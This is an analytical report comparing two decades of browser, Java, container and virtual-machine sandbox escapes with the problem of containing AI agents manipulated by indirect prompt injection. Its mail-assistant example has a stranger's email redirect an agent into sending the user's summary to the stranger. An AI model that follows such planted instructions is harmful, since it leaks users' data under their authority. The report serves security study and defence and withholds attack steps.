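# What two decades of sandbox escapes imply for containing manipulated AI agents

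## What is a sandbox, and what is a manipulated agent?

A sandbox is a boundary in software or hardware that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Engineers put one around code they do not fully trust, such as the scripts on a web page or a customer's program on a rented server, so that a fault or an attack inside it does little damage outside. An escape occurs when confined code gains access that the sandbox should have denied. Browsers, phones and cloud services have come to depend on sandboxes since the 2000s, and there is now a long public record of escapes and repairs.

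Companies now put the same barriers around AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Attackers can turn an agent to their own purposes by leaving text where it will read it, without using any of the software flaws that sandbox designers had in mind.

### How a program reaches the world outside it

A running program can use its own memory freely. For almost everything else it depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files and processes. To open a file, obtain more memory or contact another computer, the program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according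 to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's comparison of isolation methods on shayon.dev, and tens of millions of lines of code support them.

The processor keeps programs from bypassing the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version of the mechanism. A register holds the start and length of the memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. Only code running with a "privileged" bit switched on can change the register. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor (now called the kernel) at a planned entry point. Modern processors use more elaborate tables, but a program still can't give itself kernel privileges and must ask the kernel to perform privileged operations.

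A sandbox limits which of a program's requests will succeed. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes an early sandbox, Janus, built on the assumption that an application can do little harm if its access to the operating system is "appropriately restricted". What counts as appropriate is fairly clear for a document viewer but much less clear for an agent.

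### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ in how much the confined code shares with the host, the machine and system it runs on. In-process sandboxes share the most. The untrusted code runs inside another program, in the same address space, and only a compiler or a language runtime confines it. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, did this by rewriting the machine code of an untrusted module. Before each write or jump whose target they could not verify in advance, they inserted two arithmetic instructions that force the upper bits of the address to match the module's own segment of memory, so a stray write lands in the module's own data. This technique, which they called sandboxing, slowed their test programs by 4% on average. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers and on servers, restricts code further. The code cannot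 make system calls and can use only the functions that the host program supplies.

In a process sandbox, the untrusted program has its own memory but shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and a filter limits which system calls it can make. Janus intercepted these calls through a tracing facility that the operating system provided for debugging, and blocked any call that no rule explicitly allowed. It could also check a call's arguments, for example to let a viewer write files in only one directory. Web browsers now run web page code in similarly confined processes. On Linux the usual filter is seccomp, but the kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that such filtering "isn't a sandbox" on its own. It reduces the kernel's attack surface, meaning the interfaces through which an attacker can send it input, and leaves the rest of the policy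 to other tools.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and running programs but shares the host's kernel. Linux creates this view with eight kinds of "namespace", which shayon.dev calls "visibility walls, not security boundaries", because a process that cannot see its neighbours still sends its system calls to the same kernel. Docker, the best-known container system, also blocks some 40 to 50 system calls by default, which leaves about 300 available. gVisor handles the confined program's calls in a separate program outside the kernel. This separate program reimplements around 200 system calls and makes only about 70 different calls to the host.

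A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor separates it from the host. System calls from the confined code go to that kernel, so a bug in it gives an attacker control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, in the program that imitates disks and network cards, or in the processor.

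The amount of complicated code a confined program can send input to seems to predict a sandbox's safety better than how much the program shares with its host. A WebAssembly module, for example, runs inside its host's memory, yet shayon.dev ranks it near the strong end of the scale because its interface to the host is so small, with the caveat that it can run only a limited range of programs.

### What confinement was for

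*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a "service", a program written by someone else, on confidential data. Access controls can keep the service away from everything the customer has not given it, but they cannot stop it from passing on what it did receive. Unlike a wrong answer, which at least leaves the customer with evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

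A service can leak data in many ways. It can write to a file that its owner reads later, send a message to another process, or encode data in the bill it issues or the load it puts on the machine. Lampson sorted these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical". For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. To mask the bill, the caller computes the price in advance, as on a purchase order. Even without masking, a suitably standardised bill can carry only a few bits or tens of bits.

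Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder became the standard advice for building such barriers. Least privilege means that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door who checks each request. They noted that complete mediation therefore requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Operating systems can do this tolerably well for processes and user accounts, but language models have no comparable way to identify the source of each sentence in their input.

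### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent's model produces only text, and a surrounding program, the runtime, turns some of that text into action. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace the cycle. The runtime starts a list of messages with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. From this list the model generates its next output. If the output is a tool call, the runtime executes it and appends the result to the list, and the model generates again from the longer list. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the central step into a formula:

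$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent samples its action $a_t$ from the model $f$, given the user's prompt $p$, the record $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ of earlier actions and their results, and stored memory $M_t$. The user's request and a stranger's web page are both inputs to the model, so either can shape the next action.

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email. The user asks it to summarize this week's messages about an office party and send the summary to a colleague. The assistant searches the mailbox and reads the messages it finds. In one of them, a stranger asks any assistant reading it to send the summary to the stranger too. If the model treats this request as part of its task, its next tool call will be an ordinary email sending the summary to the stranger.

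In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Researchers call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the conversation and works through material that the model retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Its examples already included assistants that read and send email. A manipulated agent is one that pursues an attacker's aim because of what it has read, while its software works as built.

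Many instructions in retrieved text are harmless or even necessary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent finds that the entry depends on another and sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. Siu and colleagues therefore define an indirect prompt injection attack as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition is good but hard to apply, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a proper request in another, and nobody can tell which from the words alone. One also has to know which input led the model to act, and Siu and colleagues treat the function for identifying that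 input as an ideal that may have no perfect implementation.

### New powers and redirected powers

Goldberg and colleagues feared a different attack in 1996, in which a user downloads a document and the file exploits a bug in the viewer that opens it. Many of the most serious bugs of this kind are memory-corruption flaws, which let crafted input overwrite a program's memory and often take control of the program. The viewer then does things its developers never programmed, with every privilege of the user's account. A sandbox works well against this attack because a viewer has no legitimate need to read private files or contact other machines. Once the sandbox blocks both, a compromised viewer can damage little beyond its own window and temporary files.

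With the mail assistant, the attacker corrupts nothing, and the kernel receives no unusual request. The assistant needs the mailbox and a connection to the mail server to work, so a sandbox that follows least privilege permits both. The attacker only redirects a power that the user gave the agent, as also happens in attacks on real products. In Lampson's terms, outgoing mail is a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more information than a bill. A user could mask part of it by fixing the recipients in advance, but fixing the wording as well would leave the assistant with little to do.

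Stronger isolation alone does not prevent data theft. According to shayon.dev, an attacker who cannot break out of a virtual machine can still send out every secret that the code inside can read if the network connection is open. Egress control, which limits where and for what purpose a confined program may send data, addresses part of the problem, but a mail assistant must still be allowed to send mail.

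The two kinds of failure can combine. An agent with a shell can run programs, so an attacker who manipulates it might get it to run code that attacks the sandbox from within. Greshake and colleagues liken processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison fairly describes the attacker's control over the model, but what the attacker can do with that control depends on the agent's tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C equates the impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Security engineers would call this the agent's blast radius.

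### The confused deputy

Redirected authority was a problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare about eleven years earlier. The compiler collected usage statistics, and the staff gave it permission to write in its home directory so it could save them. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

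Hardy traced the fault to a compiler that "serves two masters", with some authority from each and "no way to keep them apart". He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the staff granted the extra permission. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and permit its use. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler keeps a separate one for its statistics. A user without a token for the billing file then cannot direct the compiler to it.

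The mail assistant is a deputy in much the same position. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, describes the case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority. They note that the inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from strangers.

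The parallel has a limit. Hardy's compiler handled its statistics and debugging output in different parts of its code, so a programmer could attach a different token to each. An agent receives the user's wishes and the stranger's in one list of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

Two decades of sandbox escapes show how well sandboxes hold when someone tries to break out. A manipulated agent may do harm without ever trying to, so it is unclear how much of that experience applies to a deputy like this. The evidence on both escapes and manipulated agents comes from published research, vendors' advisories and public accounts of incidents. This report describes each failure by its kind and its remedy, and leaves out the steps of any attack.

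## How often have browser and process sandboxes been escaped?

Nobody can give an escape rate for browser and process sandboxes, because that would require counting all attempts, and failed ones rarely leave a public trace. Researchers instead count the flaws that vendors fix, the flaws that attackers exploit, and wins at hacking contests, and they track the prices that companies pay for working attacks. These measures can move independently. In 2026, the number of security fixes per Chrome version rose more than tenfold, with no comparable rise in known attacks.

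### What each number measures

A modern browser runs a web page's code in a sandboxed process called a renderer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the renderer can run code there, but usually needs at least one more flaw to get out. Researchers call flaws used in sequence a chain, and a chain that ends outside the sandbox a full chain. Most public counts list single flaws, so they combine flaws that let an attacker escape a sandbox with flaws that only let an attacker run code inside one.

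The number of flaws fixed depends on how hard people search and on what the vendor counts. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that, in Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs found by its own staff under three identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A count of identifiers would therefore show only three flaws. Under its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google stopped counting some memory bugs as security issues with Chrome 128, because a protection called MiraclePtr now covers them. To judge safety from a count of fixes, one would need to know how many flaws remain, or at least how much effort went into the search.

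Exploited flaws are closer to what users care about, but lists of them can include only the attacks that somebody caught. Many lists also cover only zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities and publishes a spreadsheet of known zero-days, calls its data "a failure-case for an attacker" because each entry is an attack that was detected. The team considers the share of zero-day attacks that defenders detect a key unknown. It also warns against comparing platforms, since attacks on phones and desktops probably come to light at different rates.

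Changes in reporting affect this count too. The public record shows no exploited zero-days in Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome and Edge, between 2015 and 2018, but Google said in a March 2022 post that it did not believe attackers had left Chromium alone in those years. Many browser makers had not disclosed attacks they knew of, so greater openness raised later counts. Better barriers also raise counts, because when an attack that used to take one flaw takes two or three, the same number of successful attacks produces more entries. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may raise counts further. It has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*.

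At contests such as Pwn2Own and China's Tianfu Cup, researchers attack current software for prize money. A win with a full exploit chain proves that a skilled team could escape that browser at the time. The number of wins depends on the prizes, the rules and who enters, and the results leave out teams that worked for months and gave up. A failed attempt also proves little. Ritter, a Mozilla engineer who compiled a list of browser attacks, notes that one Safari exploit failed at Pwn2Own in 2018 and the organisers bought it anyway.

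Rewards for sandbox escapes should rise as escapes become harder. The Chromium Blog (2012) announced a bonus for attacks that start with full control of a renderer and take over the browser, so the bonus is close to a price for the escape alone. According to Ritter, a Chrome flaw was worth $100,000 at the 2018 Tianfu Cup, and a chain with an escape was worth $150,000. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google still pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain.

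But bounties also depend on the supply of labour. Google cut many of its Chrome rewards in 2026. Its announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, said that AI had made it much easier to diagnose a flaw, propose a fix and find variants of known problems. The reward for a single flaw can be a very poor guide to its danger. Constantin reports that Google paid $1,000 to the finder of a Chrome flaw that attackers were exploiting by the time the fix came out. Readers also can't tell from a published price how many people could have supplied the attack, or what governments and spyware companies would have paid for it.

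### Ten years of Java exploits

Java offers the best early record of sandbox escapes. Browsers used to run small Java programs called applets from untrusted sites, and the Java runtime had to keep them away from the user's files. This in-process sandbox protected users poorly. Java was cybercriminals' main attack route in 2013 and 2014, according to a press release from Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the largest study of the attacks.

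In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues gathered 87 exploits, most for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013. They reduced each to its essential code, discarded those that did not run and merged duplicates. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three leaked information and two made the system unavailable.

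Those 56 make up 92% of the sample, but that is not an escape rate, because people mostly publish exploits that work. The sample is also skewed towards one research company, Security Explorations, which produced 52 of the original 87. It is much better evidence of why the sandbox failed than of how often it failed.

Many of the failures came from a decision to let some built-in Java functions skip the usual permission check. When a program tried something sensitive, such as opening a file, the runtime normally inspected the call stack, the list of functions that had called one another to reach that point, and refused if any of them lacked permission. The exempt functions looked only at their immediate caller and skipped this check if that caller was part of Java itself. Untrusted code could then get a trusted part of Java to make the call on its behalf.

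Holzinger and colleagues found this pattern, which Hardy named the confused deputy, in 22 of the 61 exploits. They concluded that all 22 would have failed if Java's designers had changed or replaced the functions that trusted their immediate caller. Only four exploits abused code that explicitly raised its own privileges. They suggest that privilege is easier to control when code has to request it explicitly than when it comes automatically with the caller's identity, though they call for more study.

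Patches often fixed one flaw but not its cause, so attackers could update an old exploit with a newly found flaw of the same kind. One exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a later release of Java 8. The sandbox also became harder to defend as Java added more packages of internal code that untrusted programs were not allowed to access. Java 1.7.0 had four such packages and a 2016 version had 47, and a leak from any of them could be enough to defeat the sandbox.

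### Full browser chains from 2018 to 2021

When Project Zero first published its spreadsheet, a new exploited zero-day was discovered every 17 days on average across the vendors it followed. Memory corruption was the root cause of 68% of these flaws. These figures do not separate sandbox escapes from other flaws, but Ritter's list does. It labels each flaw by its role in full browser exploit chains from 2018 to February 2021, including chains from both contests and real attacks.

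The 38 most recent entries contain 87 flaws, 42 of which Ritter labels as sandbox escapes. Thirty-one of the entries include at least one escape. Because Ritter set out to collect full chains, the list can't be used to estimate how many attackers who compromised a renderer also escaped the sandbox. Contests supplied 24 of the entries, real attacks apparently supplied 13, and one was a demonstration by Project Zero, though the origins of a few entries are partly guesswork.

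Of the 42 escapes, 27 went through the operating system and 15 through the browser's own privileged code. Because the confined process shares the host's kernel, a kernel flaw it can reach is as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the sandbox itself. Browser makers can limit how much of the kernel the process can reach, but they can't fix the kernel's flaws themselves.

Several escapes through browser code involved no memory corruption at the boundary. In one Edge exploit entered in a 2019 contest, the confined process could forge the user's clicks. A Firefox exploit in the same contest signed the user into a Firefox account and synchronised settings from it that turned off the sandbox. These were also confused deputy attacks, because the privileged process carried out a request that it should have rejected.

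### Exploited flaws in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the Google Threat Intelligence Group's latest full-year count, reports 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight flaws, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Operating systems accounted for 39.

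Charrier and colleagues take the low browser figure as a sign that hardening works. They also judge that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if attacks had not dropped, and the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Some attackers may also have moved to targets that have no sandbox. The same report describes malicious image files aimed at a Samsung system service, which processed images without sandboxing the code that read them. One memory flaw gave the attackers access to every image and video in the phone's media library. A count of sandbox escapes would miss this attack because there was no sandbox to escape.

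Every browser escape the group identified during the year depended on a component of the operating system or the hardware, so none worked against the browser's sandbox regardless of the machine underneath. The report describes five, which involved Windows, the Android system that runs apps, and graphics software for Qualcomm, Mali and Apple chips. Attackers used two of the five in attacks that took three flaws, combining each escape with one flaw in the renderer and another in the kernel or a driver.

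Labelling accounts for part of the apparent change from Ritter's list, where 15 of 42 escapes went through the browser. Ritter files an Android-only flaw in Chrome's own interface code under "Browser", while Charrier and colleagues treat a flaw as specific to a system even when browser code was partly at fault. In three of their five examples, by their own description, the browser had failed to validate something or had passed on a wrong value. The low browser total may also understate escapes, since a kernel flaw used to break out of a browser is presumably listed under operating systems.

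### The jump in discovery in 2026

In April 2026 Chrome's security team was receiving more reports because AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities, according to Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026). By March the team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google had also built a system of AI agents that search Chrome's code for flaws. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

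One of the bugs Google found, a sandbox escape, had been in the code for more than 13 years. It would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser's privileged process into reading files on the user's computer. No one can say whether an attacker found it during those years, and counts of known escapes could not have included it before 2026.

Google was still fixing hundreds of Chrome flaws at a time in the autumn. Arghire covered three of the updates for SecurityWeek in *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* and *Chrome 158 Patches 204 Vulnerabilities* (all 2026). On 2 December KBY Technologies' *Chrome 158.0.8127.107* reported another 229 fixes, of which Google rated 21 critical. Those four updates, released over eight weeks, contained 1,033 fixes, nearly as many as Chrome 149 and 150 combined. Google was moving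 to a new version every two weeks, with security updates in between, so each version had less time to collect fixes. The drop from 536 fixes per version to 204 therefore doesn't show that flaws are running out.

The number of security bugs fixed in Firefox jumped similarly. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found 271 of the April bugs in a single evaluation. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

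Mozilla published details of 12 of its recent finds, and five concern a sandbox boundary. Three would let a compromised content process, Firefox's equivalent of a renderer, attack the privileged parent process. A fourth would do so only if combined with a second, hypothetical flaw in the image-decoding code. The fifth escapes from an in-process sandbox that Firefox puts around third-party libraries. Mozilla wanted the 12 to cover a range of subsystems and calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary", so they can't be used to estimate the share of sandbox flaws among all 423 finds. When searching for escapes, the model could also treat the confined process as already under an attacker's control, so it did not have to find a way to compromise that process first.

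Mozilla's logs also record failed attempts, which the other measures omit. The model repeatedly tried one kind of escape that outside researchers had used in earlier years, and a change in Firefox's design blocked it each time. Mozilla doesn't say how many of these attempts there were. If vendors published such figures, researchers could calculate how often attempts succeed, although only for a tool in a laboratory and not for real attackers.

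### Why more fixes need not mean more attacks

Known attacks have not risen as fast as the fixes. In *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, Kovacs (2026) counted eight Chrome zero-days exploited in 2026 by 10 November. That is at least as many as Charrier and colleagues recorded for all browsers in 2025, so the counts give no evidence of a decline. But if attacks had risen in line with the fixes, there would have been dozens of exploited zero-days. The comparison is rough because different people compiled the two counts and some of the year's attacks will come to light later.

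At least three of the eight flaws let attackers run code inside the sandbox but not escape it. Poireault's *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports this about a flaw from June, Constantin about one from September, and Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026) about the one from November. An attacker who wanted the victim's files would have needed another flaw to escape. Either the attackers had one that nobody has publicly connected to these attacks, or they settled for what they could reach from inside the sandbox.

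A flaw exists before anyone finds it. The 13-year-old escape was just as dangerous in 2025, when no list included it, and the fix stopped anyone who had been using it secretly. Google makes this argument when it writes that a rise in bugs found and fixed "is not a sign of failure".

Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it produces certain kinds of memory error, generally without checking whether anyone could build an attack on it. It says one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The share of fixed flaws that attackers are known to have exploited is therefore a poor measure of risk, and it varies widely with the size of the update. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) described an update with 230 fixes, including one for a flaw known to have been exploited. The update that Kovacs described also fixed one known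 exploited flaw, but had only nine fixes in total.

The growth in fixes helps users only if defenders find and repair the important flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the count of fixes does not measure that. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against people who have not yet installed the update. Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, and Charrier and colleagues expected them to use it in 2026 to find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster.

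### Are the flaws finite?

Mozilla concluded from its results that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all (*The zero-days are numbered*, April 2026). It argued that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour finding it, while defenders have to search everything and have never had enough experts. Mozilla judged the new model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. If machines can find whatever people can find, finding flaws takes much less expert labour and the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla also did not expect an endless supply of stranger flaws, because the model had found nothing beyond the reach of an elite human researcher, and people design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it.

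Any fixed body of code has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be enormous, so this alone doesn't show that defenders can find them all. The age of the bugs gives some support to that stronger claim. Mozilla's examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, which suggests a backlog that built up over decades and that a thorough search could clear.

People searching independently have also found the same flaws. Ritter describes a Chrome flaw that one team used at the Tianfu Cup in 2018 and that attackers, who had apparently found it themselves, used in a real campaign. Such overlap would be very rare if the supply of usable flaws were practically unlimited.

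Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. Suppose one search finds $n_1$ flaws, an independent search finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear in both. The total is then roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

A large overlap between two searches means few flaws remain. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as those by AI models and human researchers may well do. Google and Mozilla both describe removing duplicate reports, so they probably have the data, but neither post gives the overlap. Published overlap figures would be a much better test of Mozilla's claim than monthly totals.

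The totals alone are weak evidence of whether the flaws are running out, because the search for them has not been constant. Google runs its models over the same code repeatedly, since the results differ each time and newer models find more. Two weeks after announcing that the defects were finite, Mozilla wrote that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". Chrome's totals in December still showed no clear decline.

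New code also brings new flaws, so a backlog shrinks only while repairs outpace additions. In May 2026, Google's automated checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in new Chrome code before they reached users. Google does not say what share of new flaws the checks catch, but if they catch most, Chrome's backlog was falling quickly that month, because the team was removing hundreds of old ones. Mozilla warns in a footnote to its own argument that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and the complexity of their bugs may grow as fast as the ability to find them.

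The claim also covers only Firefox's own code, and a sandbox depends on much more. Chrome has more than 2,300 third-party dependencies and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. Any browser also relies on a kernel and graphics drivers that other companies write and repair on their own schedules. Most of the escapes in Ritter's list went through the operating system, and fixing every flaw in Firefox would not close that route.

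## How often have containers and virtual machines been escaped?

Containers rely on the host's kernel, just as browser sandboxes do. Every year since 2017, researchers have reported flaws that let a container reach its host. They have reported only a handful of such flaws in gVisor and Firecracker, two designs that keep the confined program away from the host's kernel. As with browsers, these are counts of flaws, not escape rates. They also come from a period when few people had the skill to find such flaws, and that seems to be changing.

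### What a container is made of

Tools such as Docker build containers out of several Linux kernel features. Besides namespaces and a system-call filter, they use control groups, which limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a process can use. These limits stop one container from using up resources that others need, but they do nothing to prevent an escape. Linux also splits the administrator's powers into separate permissions called "capabilities", which are not the tokens that Hardy proposed. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) found that Docker gave a container 14 of the 38 permissions by default.

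A program called the container runtime, usually runc, sets all this up using the host's administrator rights and then starts the confined program.

The kernel enforces all these limits, so an attacker who takes control of it can remove them all at once. The filter helps only when reaching the flaw requires a call that it blocks. If an exploitable flaw can be reached through a call that Docker allows, code in any container on the machine could use it to escape. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in the two years to 20 May 2026. They considered it infeasible to work out how many of these apply to each kind of sandbox, so the total doesn't show how many would have allowed an escape.

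### How gVisor and Firecracker avoid the shared kernel

gVisor's developers call its second kernel, the program that answers system calls in place of the host's kernel, the Sentry. They wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language, and it passes requests for files to a separate helper process. An attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry first, and then get from the Sentry to the host using only the calls that the Sentry's own filter allows. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 allowed calls in the version they tested. They also checked 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on. A program could reach five of them from inside gVisor and 11 from inside a product built on runc.

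Firecracker gives each workload a small virtual machine, or guest. KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, uses features of the processor to keep the guest's memory apart from the host's. Firecracker is a program on the host that sets up the machine and imitates its few devices. Each imitated device adds code that the guest can send input to, so Firecracker's developers left out conveniences such as adding processors to a running machine or giving it direct access to a graphics card, as shayon.dev explains. Firecracker also runs under a filter that allows 55 host calls, which limits what an attacker who takes it over can do. Both designs are somewhat slower or use somewhat more memory than a plain container.

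### Testing ordinary exploits inside a container

Lin and colleagues measured how much protection a default container adds. In October 2017 they took the 400 latest Linux exploits from a public database and kept the 223 that might work against a container. After removing near-duplicates and exploits that failed even on plain Linux, they ran the remaining 88 with and without Docker. Fifty of the 88, or 57%, still worked inside a container.

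That figure has little to do with escapes, because most of the 50 attacked a web application or another program inside the container, which containers are not designed to protect from outsiders. The relevant exploits are the 37 that raise the attacker's privileges, since full administrator rights would let an attacker undo the isolation. Only four of the 37 worked in a default container, and 11 worked when the container also had permission to configure the network, which some real services need.

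Under Docker's default settings, the kernel's permissions, call filter and access rules blocked 86% of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups, the features people usually mean by "container", blocked 22%. Some exploits count in both shares because more than one mechanism blocked them. All 11 successful exploits ended by calling the same kernel function to obtain administrator rights, and restricting that function blocked all 11 with negligible overhead.

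These exploits were generally written for ordinary Linux systems. An attacker trying to escape a container would adapt the exploit to the container's restrictions, so four in 37 probably understates what a skilled attacker could have done even in 2017.

### Kernel flaws or runtime flaws?

Google has paid researchers since 2020 to break into a test version of its container service. Everything in the service was in scope, but Google (2022) reported that every successful entry so far had escaped a container through a flaw in the Linux kernel. Google (2023) reported that by June 2023 the programme had received 42 kernel exploits and paid $1.8 million. In the final year of that period, 60% of the entries exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output. Every entry that got past Google's experimental defences also exploited io_uring. In response, Google limited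 io_uring to trusted components in its own products.

The number of winners cannot show how often escapes succeed, because the rules cap it. In kernelCTF, Google's successor programme, only the first entry against each version of the main target earned a reward, and a new version came out every two to four weeks. Escapes through the kernel were still possible in 2025. A digest headed *Exploiting the CVE-2025-21756 1-day vulnerability* describes how one team used a flaw from that year, other than the one in its heading, to beat every kernelCTF target and earn $82,000.

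By contrast, NanoVMs' *last year in container security* lists 16 container escapes from January 2025 to early February 2026, none of which involved the kernel. Half exploited flaws in container runtimes, and the other half exploited flaws in surrounding software, such as tools that manage groups of containers. NanoVMs sells a rival technology and sorted the flaws by its own judgement, but its list is public and the result is plausible.

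Both results can be right, because they come from different sources. The public catalogue lists a kernel flaw as a kernel flaw, even if it allows escape from every container on the machine, so a search for container flaws will miss it. Google's contestants probably could not use many runtime flaws. *Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists nine flaws in runc that involve file paths, and eight of them arise before the container's first process starts. To exploit those eight, an attacker generally needs some control over the container's contents or settings, and a program already running inside the container starts too late to use them.

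runc has had serious escapes since at least 2019, when a malicious container could overwrite the runtime itself on the host, as *Towards Improving Container Security* describes. In January 2024 the cause was a reference to the host's files that runc had failed to close. Three more escapes followed together in November 2025, and CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) gives at least two of them a severity of 7.3 out of 10. Fan and colleagues list another path flaw in runc from 2026. Of the 16 runc vulnerabilities on record, Andronchik and Lokhmakov class 13 as escapes.

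Many of these flaws follow one pattern. A tool with administrator rights on the host copies a file or attaches a folder for a container, and the container has some influence over the path. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, can redirect the tool to the host's own files. Sometimes the tool never checks where the path leads, and sometimes the container changes the path after the check but before the tool uses it. The tool is another confused deputy, and the kernel cannot catch the mistake because it does not track whether a file belongs to the host or to a container. Researchers have proposed a kernel change that would fix this, but Linux's maintainers have not adopted it.

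Fan and colleagues found 47 such flaws in container software from 2017 to 2026. In one case, developers fixed a runc flaw catalogued in 2019, reintroduced it while fixing another from 2021, and learned of the mistake only in 2023. The same errors also appear in new software. Fifteen of the 47 have 2026 catalogue numbers, compared with eight from 2025, and seven of those 15 are in sandboxes or other software for AI agents.

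### The record of virtual machines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox engines over the two years to 20 May 2026:

| Engine | Design | Published flaws | Flaws that could allow an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

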